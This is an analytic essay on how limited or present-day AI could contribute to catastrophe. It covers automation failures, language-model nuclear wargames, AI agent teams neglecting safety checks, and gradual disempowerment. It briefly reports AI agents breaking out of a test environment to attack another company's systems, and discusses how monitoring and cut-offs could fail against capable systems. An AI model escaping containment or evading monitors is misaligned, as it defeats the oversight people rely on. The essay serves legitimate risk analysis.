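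The kind of system involved makes little difference to the claim that only human-level AI can be catastrophic. The model in the 2025 spying campaign was useful to hackers at a time when even the best AI agents failed on nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

The sceptic's doubts about progress do have some bearing on misuse, however. General-purpose models tend to get better at biology and hacking as they get better at other things, so someone who expects them to stop improving soon has a reason to expect less help for attackers. But that person would have to believe that progress will stop almost at once, not just that AI will take another thirty years to match people at everything. The models of 2025 could already do most of the work in a spying campaign, and those of 2026 have stopped making several of the mistakes that held novices back in the laboratory.

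## Limited systems given too much authority

An AI system can cause a disaster without anyone using it as a weapon or intending harm, if people have put it in charge of something powerful and cannot stop it in time. On this view, danger depends less on how intelligent a system is than on what it has access to, how fast it acts and who can overrule it.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early version of this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He pointed out that machines were already much faster and more precise than people at a limited range of tasks. A machine could therefore outperform people without being more intelligent, and they might not understand what it had done until long after it had finished.

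An off switch solves this problem only if people know when to use it. Wiener compared people who don't know this to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work normally but who cannot stand up because he cannot feel his body's position. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it to produce as much as possible, he could go bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

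Wiener's gravest example was nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that countries would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to train on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that won under those rules but destroyed the country.

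In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, Marcus applied a similar idea to language models in 2023. He did not think they had much to do with AGI, but he worried about "mediocre AI", meaning unreliable software with huge numbers of users and growing access to the world. The start-up Adept had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any program. Marcus argued that power often matters more than intelligence, since "a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world".

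The example of an idiot with nuclear codes makes disaster sound too easy. The codes are dangerous only because other people have built the weapons, and nuclear states take great care to keep idiots away from them. A mediocre system likewise gets authority only if somebody grants it, so anyone making the argument has to explain why sensible organisations would grant it and why their precautions would fail.

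### Why precautions fail

The sociologist Charles Perrow tried to explain failed precautions in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. He argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system's parts fit together, though they may be very rare. Two conditions have to hold:

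- Complex interaction means that parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot quickly understand.
- Tight coupling means that there is little slack. Each step quickly forces the next, and nobody can easily pause the process or isolate the part that has failed.

At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed. Another instrument indicated too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and much of the reactor's core melted.

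Perrow sorted many kinds of organisation by his two conditions. Four of his examples show why he thought the combination was so dangerous.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interaction | A post office, where a broken sorting machine delays some letters | A dam, where a failure may be sudden but is easy to recognise |
| Complex interaction | A university, where a confusing dispute between departments can wait a month | A nuclear power station, where operators may have minutes to understand a failure nobody has seen before |

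The two conditions also call for opposite kinds of management. People facing a strange failure need the freedom to improvise, but a process with no slack needs strict rules that everyone follows immediately. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

Other researchers thought Perrow too pessimistic. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley studied American aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. They credited this to constant training, plenty of backup, and rules that let even junior staff stop an operation. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. He found far more close calls than the optimists would have expected,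 and concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. But the optimists could still point out that no American nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident.

Another criticism, made by the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, is that Perrow gave no good way to measure complexity or tight coupling. After an accident, it is easy to say that the system must have had both. Perrow also blamed several famous disasters, including the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, on ordinary negligence. His theory is therefore more useful as a list of warning signs than as a forecast. Intelligence is not on that list, but AI can add to both complexity and coupling. Nobody can fully trace why a large model gives a particular answer, and a model that acts in seconds leaves people little time to notice a mistake.

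### A false alarm and a market crash

Neither of the two best-known close calls with automated systems involved modern AI. The first happened in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983. Soviet satellites monitored American missile fields for the glare of rocket engines. That night, sunlight reflected off high clouds at an angle the system's designers had not allowed for, and the satellites registered it as a missile launch. Computers in a bunker near Moscow rated the warning highly reliable and soon showed four more launches. The Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with the United States were very bad, so an attack was conceivable. If the duty officer had confirmed the warning, Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide whether to fire back.

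The officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. He later said he had put the odds at about 50–50. His superiors might also have waited for the radar, so nobody can know whether Petrov prevented a war. But the faulty warning did reach a person, and he stopped it by using general knowledge of how wars start, which the computers lacked.

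The second case is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour. According to the American regulators who investigated it, it began with a simple instruction:

1. At 2.32 in the afternoon an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed that of 500 large American companies. The firm told the program to aim for 9 per cent of the trading volume in the previous minute, and set no limit on price or time.
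2. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.
3. All this trading raised the volume, so the program sold even faster, although few other buyers had appeared.
4. The price of the contracts fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. Many automated traders in ordinary shares then stopped trading, and some shares in large companies changed hands for a cent.

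At 2.45 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, though some shares kept swinging wildly for another 15 minutes. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The futures exchange's operator disputed how much the selling program had mattered. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with fake orders, and prosecutors said he had contributed to the crash.

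The selling program did what the firm had told it to do, much like Wiener's bottle factory. Neither it nor the satellite software had goals or any understanding of the world, so a system does not need human-like intelligence to set off a dangerous chain of events. But people stopped both chains, and writers on this subject choose these cases because they are dramatic, so they are not evidence of how often such failures happen or how many automated systems run for decades without one. The market crash was also unusually easy to contain compared with a missile launch, which nobody can cancel, because an exchange can pause for five seconds and cancel a trade.

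The false alarm is a reason not to take comfort in the limits of present AI. In this case the danger came from the machine's limited ability, since a better warning system would have recognised sunlight. People were protected because no machine in 1983 could do Petrov's job. A language model can read several reports, weigh them and recommend a response in fluent prose, which makes it much more tempting to give it part of that job.

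### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In a nuclear crisis, a language model would most likely help prepare the assessments and options that a leader sees. Several studies have tested what models recommend. The most elaborate, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

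Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. None of the models chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 looked fairly safe in games without a deadline, where it used nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time, but it used them in every game with a deadline. Payne warns that he could not completely separate the effect of the deadlines from the effects of other features of those scenarios.

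All-out nuclear war broke out three times in the simulated games, but a model chose it only once, and that model was Gemini. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one. This caused the other two wars, after GPT-5.2 had chosen an extreme action short of all-out war. This seems to fit the pattern Perrow described, since the models had left no room for error.

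These games had a winner, and Payne had the models play national leaders, one of whom he described as tolerant of risk. All the players were models, so the games cannot show whether people would have been more careful under the same rules.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint with a simpler method. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. They asked eight models to pick from a fixed list of responses, and asked each model every version of every question five times. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were more common. Depending on the model, between 8 and 23 per cent of answers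 involved a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so its results can be compared directly. A game offers more chances to use a nuclear weapon than a single question does, because it lasts about 16 turns on average. But even an independent 2 per cent chance on each turn would lead to nuclear use in only about 28 per cent of 16-turn games, compared with 64 per cent for GPT-5.2. Playing against an opponent while threats build up on both sides probably explains much of the remaining difference. A low rate on single questions is therefore poor evidence that a model would give restrained advice through a long crisis.

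The models also gave different answers to the same question. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would see a confident recommendation and no sign that asking again might produce the opposite. Language can also affect the answer. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues report on nine models that played a game in which only one of two invented countries had nuclear weapons. Some were far less likely to recommend a strike when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

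Earlier wargames had similar results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes one in which models played eight countries through a simulated 14-day crisis. All the models escalated at first, and none had de-escalated by the end. The paper also notes that leaders often need to slow a crisis down so that tempers can cool. The speed of AI advice, one of its main attractions, could therefore be a drawback in a crisis.

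### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. China and the United States said so jointly in November 2024, and in October 2026 an Indian delegate told a UN meeting that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports.

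Most of these promises concern the final decision, but the person making it can still rely on a false warning. In 1983 a person was in charge throughout, but the information he received was wrong. France and Britain have used broader wording, which covers human involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions.

The UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, goes further and calls for human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command, control and communications system, including any part that uses AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Britain, France, Russia, Israel, North Korea and the United States among the opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so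 no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

These votes suggest that the nine governments want to keep the option of using AI in warning and planning, but they don't show that the governments want machines to launch missiles. According to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Britain, France and the United States objected that the text ignored the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command, and Russia wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the matter among themselves first. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation also opposed a companion resolution on military AI, which it saw as a step towards centralised global control of a critical technology. On 4 December 2026 the 75 countries in the treaty that bans nuclear weapons again called for human control, at a conference that all nine nuclear-armed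 states boycotted, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

The resolution is not binding, and nobody has settled what "human control" means in practice. RSIS warns that a model's recommendation can look more objective than a colleague's opinion, so operators under pressure may rely on it too much. A leader who has a few minutes to act and sees one assessment and two options drafted by a model is formally in control but has little chance to exercise that control. RSIS also points to a shortage of data for training or testing such systems, a milder form of the problem that Wiener saw in 1960.

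### The same model, alone and in a team

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually direct evidence that a system's arrangement matters, because its experiments changed the arrangement and kept the model the same. In one test, AI agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions said that treatment costs $4,000, that a discharge costs $500 and that a missed case is fatal. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 a patient. The agents could not meet both targets, so they had to choose between safety and money.

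One experiment compared programs written by a single AI agent with programs written by a team, in which an AI project manager split the work among eight AI programmers. In sepsis detection, programs from teams of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than programs the model wrote alone. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while teams of the other models did 12 to 17 points worse than single agents. So a more capable model does not reliably make a safer team, and a test of one agent is a poor guide to how a group will behave.

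The main cause in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing patients, or to fix the fault once they had noticed it. These three differences accounted for 84 per cent of the gap, but for much less in the news task. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and give one agent responsibility for the whole system, with the authority to change anyone's code.

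This evidence is clearly limited, because all five models came from Anthropic and the researchers made the goals conflict on purpose. They also used another Claude model, which already knew how each run had turned out, to find the lapses in the records. But organisations assume that more reviewers mean more safety, and Sagan has argued that backup can fail among people for much the same reason, because each person expects someone else to catch the mistake.

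### An AI tool in the hands of thieves

The theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026 shows what can happen when an intruder takes over a system an organisation trusts. The FBI blamed North Korea and put the loss at more than $6 billion in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance* (2026). Fakti's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026) summarises the company's preliminary report. In June an employee trying to install an AI programming tool downloaded a file the hackers had tampered with, which helped them learn who was responsible for the company's wallets. In September they lured another developer into a fake job interview and persuaded him to download a test project containing malicious code.

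On 20 October the hackers used this developer's computer and a Binance AI tool to reach the machines of two more engineers. From there they obtained permission to install software on the company's systems. Nine days later they broke into the service that approves transfers and took 233 million units of one currency from five wallets in four minutes. Binance stopped withdrawals, but the theft continued because the hackers had prepared a way to keep moving funds on the Ethereum network. The five-second halt in 2010 had worked because the traders were not trying to get round it.

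The AI was involved in one of the theft's many steps, and most of the others relied on old ways of tricking people. The thieves might have done just as well with any internal tool that had the same access, and Binance's findings are still preliminary. The case supports the fairly modest claim that an organisation takes on a risk whenever it gives an AI tool access to its systems, even if the tool has no harmful aims and little skill at hacking.

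### Putting the safeguards outside the model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The harm is in the linked web page, which the model has no access to, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

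Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, such as software that scans incoming mail. They still think it is useful to test models by trying to misuse them, mainly as early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They want outside organisations to lead this testing, because a company that found its own model useful to hackers might have no way to prevent that use, and so has a reason not to look. The essay is mostly about misuse, but they think its argument also applies, less strongly, to accidents. They accept a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

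Their longer essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) extends this to powerful future systems. It argues that people should worry less about how capable AI becomes and more about how much power they give it. Engineers already have many ways to limit that power, such as giving a program only the access it needs, monitoring it, and building in automatic cut-offs like the one that interrupted the flash crash. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to want such controls, because a system that nobody can control is usually bad for business.

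For dangers that nobody foresees, they recommend resilience, which means making society better able to absorb and recover from shocks. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful models in a few trusted hands. Nonproliferation would be difficult to enforce as training gets cheaper, and if one model leaked, a society that had relied on secrecy would have few other defences. Resilience includes better computer security, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, much of which would be worth having even if AI progress stopped.

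This is a good policy for phishing and market crashes, where people can recover and improve their defences. It is much weaker against irreversible harms like a nuclear exchange, where prevention has to work the first time.

Safety depends partly on the model, so the slogan that safety is not a property of the model also goes too far. A reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property* argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in its surroundings, and that deciding where each belongs takes careful judgement. The nuclear benchmark supports this. Jensen and colleagues gave all eight models the same questions, but GLM-4.7 chose nuclear threats or nuclear use almost three times as often as ERNIE 4.5, so the choice of model would matter to anyone who had to use one of them.

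### When capability brings authority

Wiener thought that intelligence mattered too. He compared a machine to a slave whose owner wants him to be both clever and obedient, and wrote that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He thought that as machines worked at a higher level, the day when they might dominate people would come closer.

His worry suggests two objections to the claim that access matters more than cleverness. The first is that people give more authority to systems that work well. The table uses invented figures to compare a mediocre assistant, whose work people check, with a much better agent they have learned to trust.

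| | Mediocre assistant | Trusted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a day | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Error rate | 5% | 0.1% |
| Errors a day | 50 | 1,000 |
| Share of errors that people catch | 90% | 10% |
| Errors that nobody catches | 5 | 900 |

The trusted agent is fifty times as reliable per decision but makes 180 times as many mistakes that nobody catches. An organisation could avoid this by using the better agent for the same 1,000 decisions and continuing to check them, but checking costs money and seems wasteful when it almost never finds a mistake. A good record may also be misleading. If a bank's agent has moved money for a year without a mistake, that is good evidence of how it performs on ordinary days but very little evidence of how it would perform in a flash crash like that of 6 May 2010.

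The other objection is that a capable system can obtain access that nobody gave it. The selling program of 2010 could only sell, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and attacked another company's systems. How much access such agents have depends partly on how capable they are, so people cannot judge the two separately. Monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs work less well against a system that is good at finding ways around them.

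Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenders will have capable AI too, and that a company does not have to outwit an agent to withhold a password. That answer is reasonable at present, since no agent in METR's collection of incidents effectively disabled the software monitoring it. But METR's reviewers also thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because the models were not capable enough, which suggests that outside controls have not yet been seriously tested.

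These objections make capability more important, but they do not make human-level AI the threshold. An agent can be given authority over payments or patient records because it is good at that one job, and getting past a safeguard takes particular skills in hacking or deception. The case for limiting access is therefore strong well before AI matches people in general. *AI 2027* predicts very rapid progress, but its writers agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that current systems should not control anything critical. Withholding authority from a new system is also much easier than taking it back after an organisation has dismissed the people who did the work.

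## Harm that accumulates without a single decisive event

AI could also do great harm without any accident or attack that people would recognise as the start of a disaster. Companies, governments and individuals might each have a good reason to use AI a little more, but their combined choices might produce a society that is more fragile or no longer serves its people. Researchers have described this in three distinct ways. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that existing AI can make other catastrophes, such as pandemics and nuclear war, more likely. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that many smaller harms from AI could weaken society until something makes it collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society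 because it no longer needs them.

| Account | What builds up | How it ends | What AI must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a risk factor | Distrust, division, surveillance and rivalry between states | A known danger, such as a pandemic, does more damage than it otherwise would | Choose what people see online, recognise faces, help with hacking |
| Accumulative risk | Several kinds of harm that make one another worse | A shock starts a collapse from which society cannot recover | Do serious harm in particular areas, such as fraud or cyberattack |
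| Gradual disempowerment | Reliance on machines in place of people | People cannot steer the economy, culture or the state, even to meet their basic needs | Do most work and make most decisions better or more cheaply than people |

### How present AI could make other disasters worse

An existential risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one, though it may not be a catastrophe of that kind itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which Toby Ord discusses in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Most of humanity might survive such a war, but it could push governments to develop and use worse weapons.

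Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew a diagram of the routes by which present AI might affect known existential risks. One of them runs from social media to pandemics:

1. Social media companies earn their money from advertising, so they use AI to pick posts that keep people looking at the screen.
2. Posts that make people angry hold their attention, so the software shows more of them, along with false claims and opinions the reader already shares.
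3. People become more divided and trust their governments less.
4. When a pandemic comes, fewer people accept vaccines, masks or quarantine, and divided politicians struggle to agree on what to do.
5. The disease spreads further, so an extremely dangerous one is more likely to destroy civilisation.

The software in this chain only has to predict what somebody will look at next, which it could already do in 2022. It does not have to understand politics or medicine. The evidence is weaker for the later steps. False claims about Covid-19 spread on social media, but opposition to vaccines is much older than the internet, so it is hard to tell how much of that opposition AI caused. Covid-19 came nowhere near destroying civilisation, so nobody has observed the last step.

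Other routes in the diagram involve governments. Competition over AI could make states more hostile to one another, and so more likely to fight with nuclear or biological weapons. AI surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power permanently. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen thought rivalry between states deserved the most research because it affected five of the six sources of existential risk they considered. However, they called such comparisons speculative at best.

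### How much a risk factor adds

A common objection is that almost any technology could count as an existential risk factor. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen include the carbon dioxide from training AI, citing an estimate that training one language model emitted as much as 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. If that is enough, air travel and printing are existential risk factors too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) says the early spread of printing plausibly contributed to the religious conflicts that led to the Thirty Years' War.

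The definition does let all these things in, because it asks only whether something raises the risk and not by how much. This does not make the claim about AI false, but it makes it fairly uninformative until somebody estimates the size of the effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 2 per cent chance this century of a pandemic that would destroy civilisation if people failed to contain it. They fail 10 per cent of the time if they trust their governments and 15 per cent of the time if they do not. The loss of trust then adds

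0.02 × (0.15 − 0.10) = 0.001,

or one chance in 1,000, of an existential catastrophe. If AI caused only a fifth of the loss of trust, its contribution would be about one in 5,000. That is small, but worth some effort to prevent when the loss would be so large. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen would like to see real estimates in place of such guesses, though they expect them to be difficult to make.

AI may also reduce the same risk. If it helped scientists make vaccines so quickly that people failed only 8 per cent of the time despite the distrust, the total risk in this example would be 0.16 per cent, lower than the 0.2 per cent for a trusting society without AI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen accept that AI could be very useful against existential risks, but they did not try to estimate the net effect. Their paper therefore gives reasons to think that AI raises existential risk in some ways, but not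 that it does so overall. Governments can still act on the harmful effects separately, since faster vaccine research does not depend on software that spreads false claims about vaccines.

### How small harms could lead to collapse

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is a sudden, very large event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse it cannot recover from. She compares this to climate change, where individually minor emissions add up to a significant total. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's routes each lead to a danger that people already recognise, whereas in Kasirzadeh's account the catastrophe is the breakdown of society.

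Her method is systems analysis, which studies how connected parts affect one another. She follows a disturbance through four stages, which a power cut can illustrate:

- A disturbance starts somewhere. One power station fails.
- It spreads through connections. Other stations take over the load.
- It grows as it spreads. The extra load makes some of those stations fail, which puts still more load on the rest.
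- It crosses a threshold. The whole grid goes down, although most of the stations were working a few minutes earlier.

Kasirzadeh applies this to economic, political and military systems. For example, a government might use AI to watch its citizens. If they resist, it might then watch them more closely, weakening democratic institutions each time it does so.

A loss of resilience may go unnoticed until a shock arrives. In *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, a specialist in food and water security warns that relying too heavily on any one technique or technology reduces resilience. If most farmers in a region followed the same program's advice and planted the same crop, their harvests might improve every year until a disease attacked that crop. Until then, annual food production figures would show the improvement but not the region's greater vulnerability to disease.

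Her example, the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040 and named after the initials of its harms: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible. Criminals use huge numbers of hijacked household devices to attack power and communication networks. People censor themselves because they assume somebody is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth.

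Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people unwilling to trust one another or the authorities, which makes it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks also start to fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

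This scenario is useful for showing how one weakness could prevent recovery from another, but it does not illustrate Kasirzadeh's main claim very well. She argues that once society is fragile, even a modest disturbance could bring it down. The disturbance in her scenario is enormous, and leaving billions of people without power would be a catastrophe in a healthy society too. A better test would be to imagine the same small blackout in two societies, one that recovers within a week and one that collapses.

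The scenario also requires more capable AI than the hypothesis does. The hypothesis requires only systems that each do harm in some area, and existing ones already help criminals break into networks. But in her version of 2040, few new jobs appear, because AI maintains and improves itself and even does creative work. AI that could do all this would be close to human-level in a large part of the economy. Someone who doubts that such AI will exist by 2040 could drop the mass unemployment from the scenario and keep the manipulation, hacking and surveillance, though society would then be under less pressure.

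Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected than any past civilisation, and gives Covid-19 as an example of a local problem that quickly disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic also supports the objection, because the same connections quickly spread vaccines, money and scientific data, and no country's civilisation collapsed.

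### The trouble with long causal chains

The longer a chain of causes is, the more an estimate of its probability depends on small differences of opinion. Suppose that a catastrophe requires six steps, and that each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. Someone who gives every step a 90 per cent chance gets

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53,

or 53 per cent. Someone who gives every step a 60 per cent chance gets

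0.6⁶ ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 per cent. Both of them think each step is more likely than not, but one thinks the catastrophe more than ten times as likely as the other does.

Defenders of the accumulative hypothesis can answer that it does not depend on one chain. If there were ten separate routes to collapse, each with a 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of them led there would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40,

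or 40 per cent. This assumes that the routes are independent, which is doubtful, because a society with honest courts and well-defended networks would probably block many of them at once. Having many routes also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. If one route turned out to be impossible, its defenders could always point to the others.

Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that her model is too complex to be useful by arguing that the complexity makes it more realistic and shows what to monitor. This answers only part of the objection, because a realistic theory can still be impossible to test. She does not say where the dangerous thresholds lie or how anyone would know that society had crossed one. She leaves both questions to later research and recommends computer simulations as a next step. A simulation could show that her mechanism is possible, but not how likely it is unless the simulation's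 assumptions came from real data.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, explain why such data are hard to get, even for the much narrower question of how repeated chatbot use affects a person. There may be no single harmful answer to find, because each reply can be acceptable while a long series of them makes someone less willing to consider other views. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. If a man uses a chatbot more as he becomes isolated, the chatbot may be isolating him, or he may be using it because he is already isolated. Averages can also hide the people who suffer. Research on teenagers, for example, found that social media use was associated with better moods in some and worse moods in others.

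Li and colleagues do not take heavy use as evidence of harm, and they mention studies in which people felt briefly less lonely after using AI companions. Their paper reports no experiment. It calls for research that follows the same people over time, makes suitable comparisons, and states in advance what would count as a bad outcome. Even a clear finding that chatbots make some users more isolated would fall far short of showing that they could cause a society to collapse.

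### How people might stop mattering

Gradual disempowerment differs in that nothing has to collapse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people tolerably well partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but more because these systems need human work and thought to function. If machines replaced people, the systems would no longer need them, and people's deliberate influence would also weaken.

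People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so companies have a reason to provide it. Wages make up about 60 per cent of the American economy when it is measured by income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent when it is measured by expenditure. If machines did the work, most people would lose their main income and with it their influence over what companies produce. They might still live comfortably on government payments while deciding less and less, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, machines would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people could not afford to live.

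The paper's argument about culture starts from the point that ideas used to need people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, gave the example of the Cathars, whom he described as a Christian sect that believed in neither violence nor sex. If machines wrote, repeated and acted on ideas, a belief could keep spreading however much it harmed people.

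States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services, and they may refuse to shoot at a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil. Governments with a large oil income depend less on their citizens and are often less responsive to them. This is the best evidence in the paper, because something like the proposed mechanism already occurs in real countries without AI. But Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, so the effect is not inevitable, and it may depend on how strong a country's institutions were before the oil income began.

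Competition makes the process hard to stop. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision could lose business to one that did not, and governments are under similar pressure from rival states. A solution in one area can also create a problem in another. If the state supported everyone whose job had disappeared, those people would depend on it for their income when it no longer needed their taxes.

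### Does gradual disempowerment avoid human-level AI?

Kulveit and colleagues write that people could lose influence "even without any single transformative advance in AI capabilities". This claim is about how AI improves. It leaves open how capable AI has to become before people lose influence, because many small advances can add up to very capable AI.

The end point in their paper involves very capable AI. Their economic argument is about machines that can do "the full range of human cognitive tasks", and they expect machines to compete with people in almost every role, including as friends. Duvenaud's interview begins by supposing that human-level or better AI already exists, and the notes to the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover* describe its subject as disempowerment "in a post-AGI world". Replacing a whole workforce would take what Hendrycks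 and colleagues call "economy-level" AI, a higher standard than human-level. Someone who thinks such AI is a century away therefore has good reason to think complete disempowerment is at least that far away.

People might lose much of their influence before machines could do everything. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified economic model in which wages rise at first, as AI takes over some tasks, and then collapse before automation is complete. The machines would not have to be general either, since many specialised systems could together replace most workers.

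*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in real life, suggests that there will probably be an even earlier stage, in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with fully autonomous AI. If these teams win because they are more efficient, and if their members let the assistant distort their judgement, much important work could drift away from what people value even while people still hold every job. The study treats deferring to a machine as harmful only when it leaves someone with a false picture of the world or with values that are not really their own. It describes gradual disempowerment as more permanent and widespread than anything that happens to one user.

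This early stage requires useful and persuasive assistants, which already exist. It is much less certain that the later stages would follow. A sceptic about human-level AI can therefore reasonably dismiss the final outcome for now, but has much less reason to dismiss the early stage.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe societies that slide towards disaster with little resistance. He argues that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People form opinions about new technology and act on them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. The European Union, with its tradition of protecting workers, may also absorb job losses better than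 the United States, so disempowerment that is both global and permanent seems unlikely to him.

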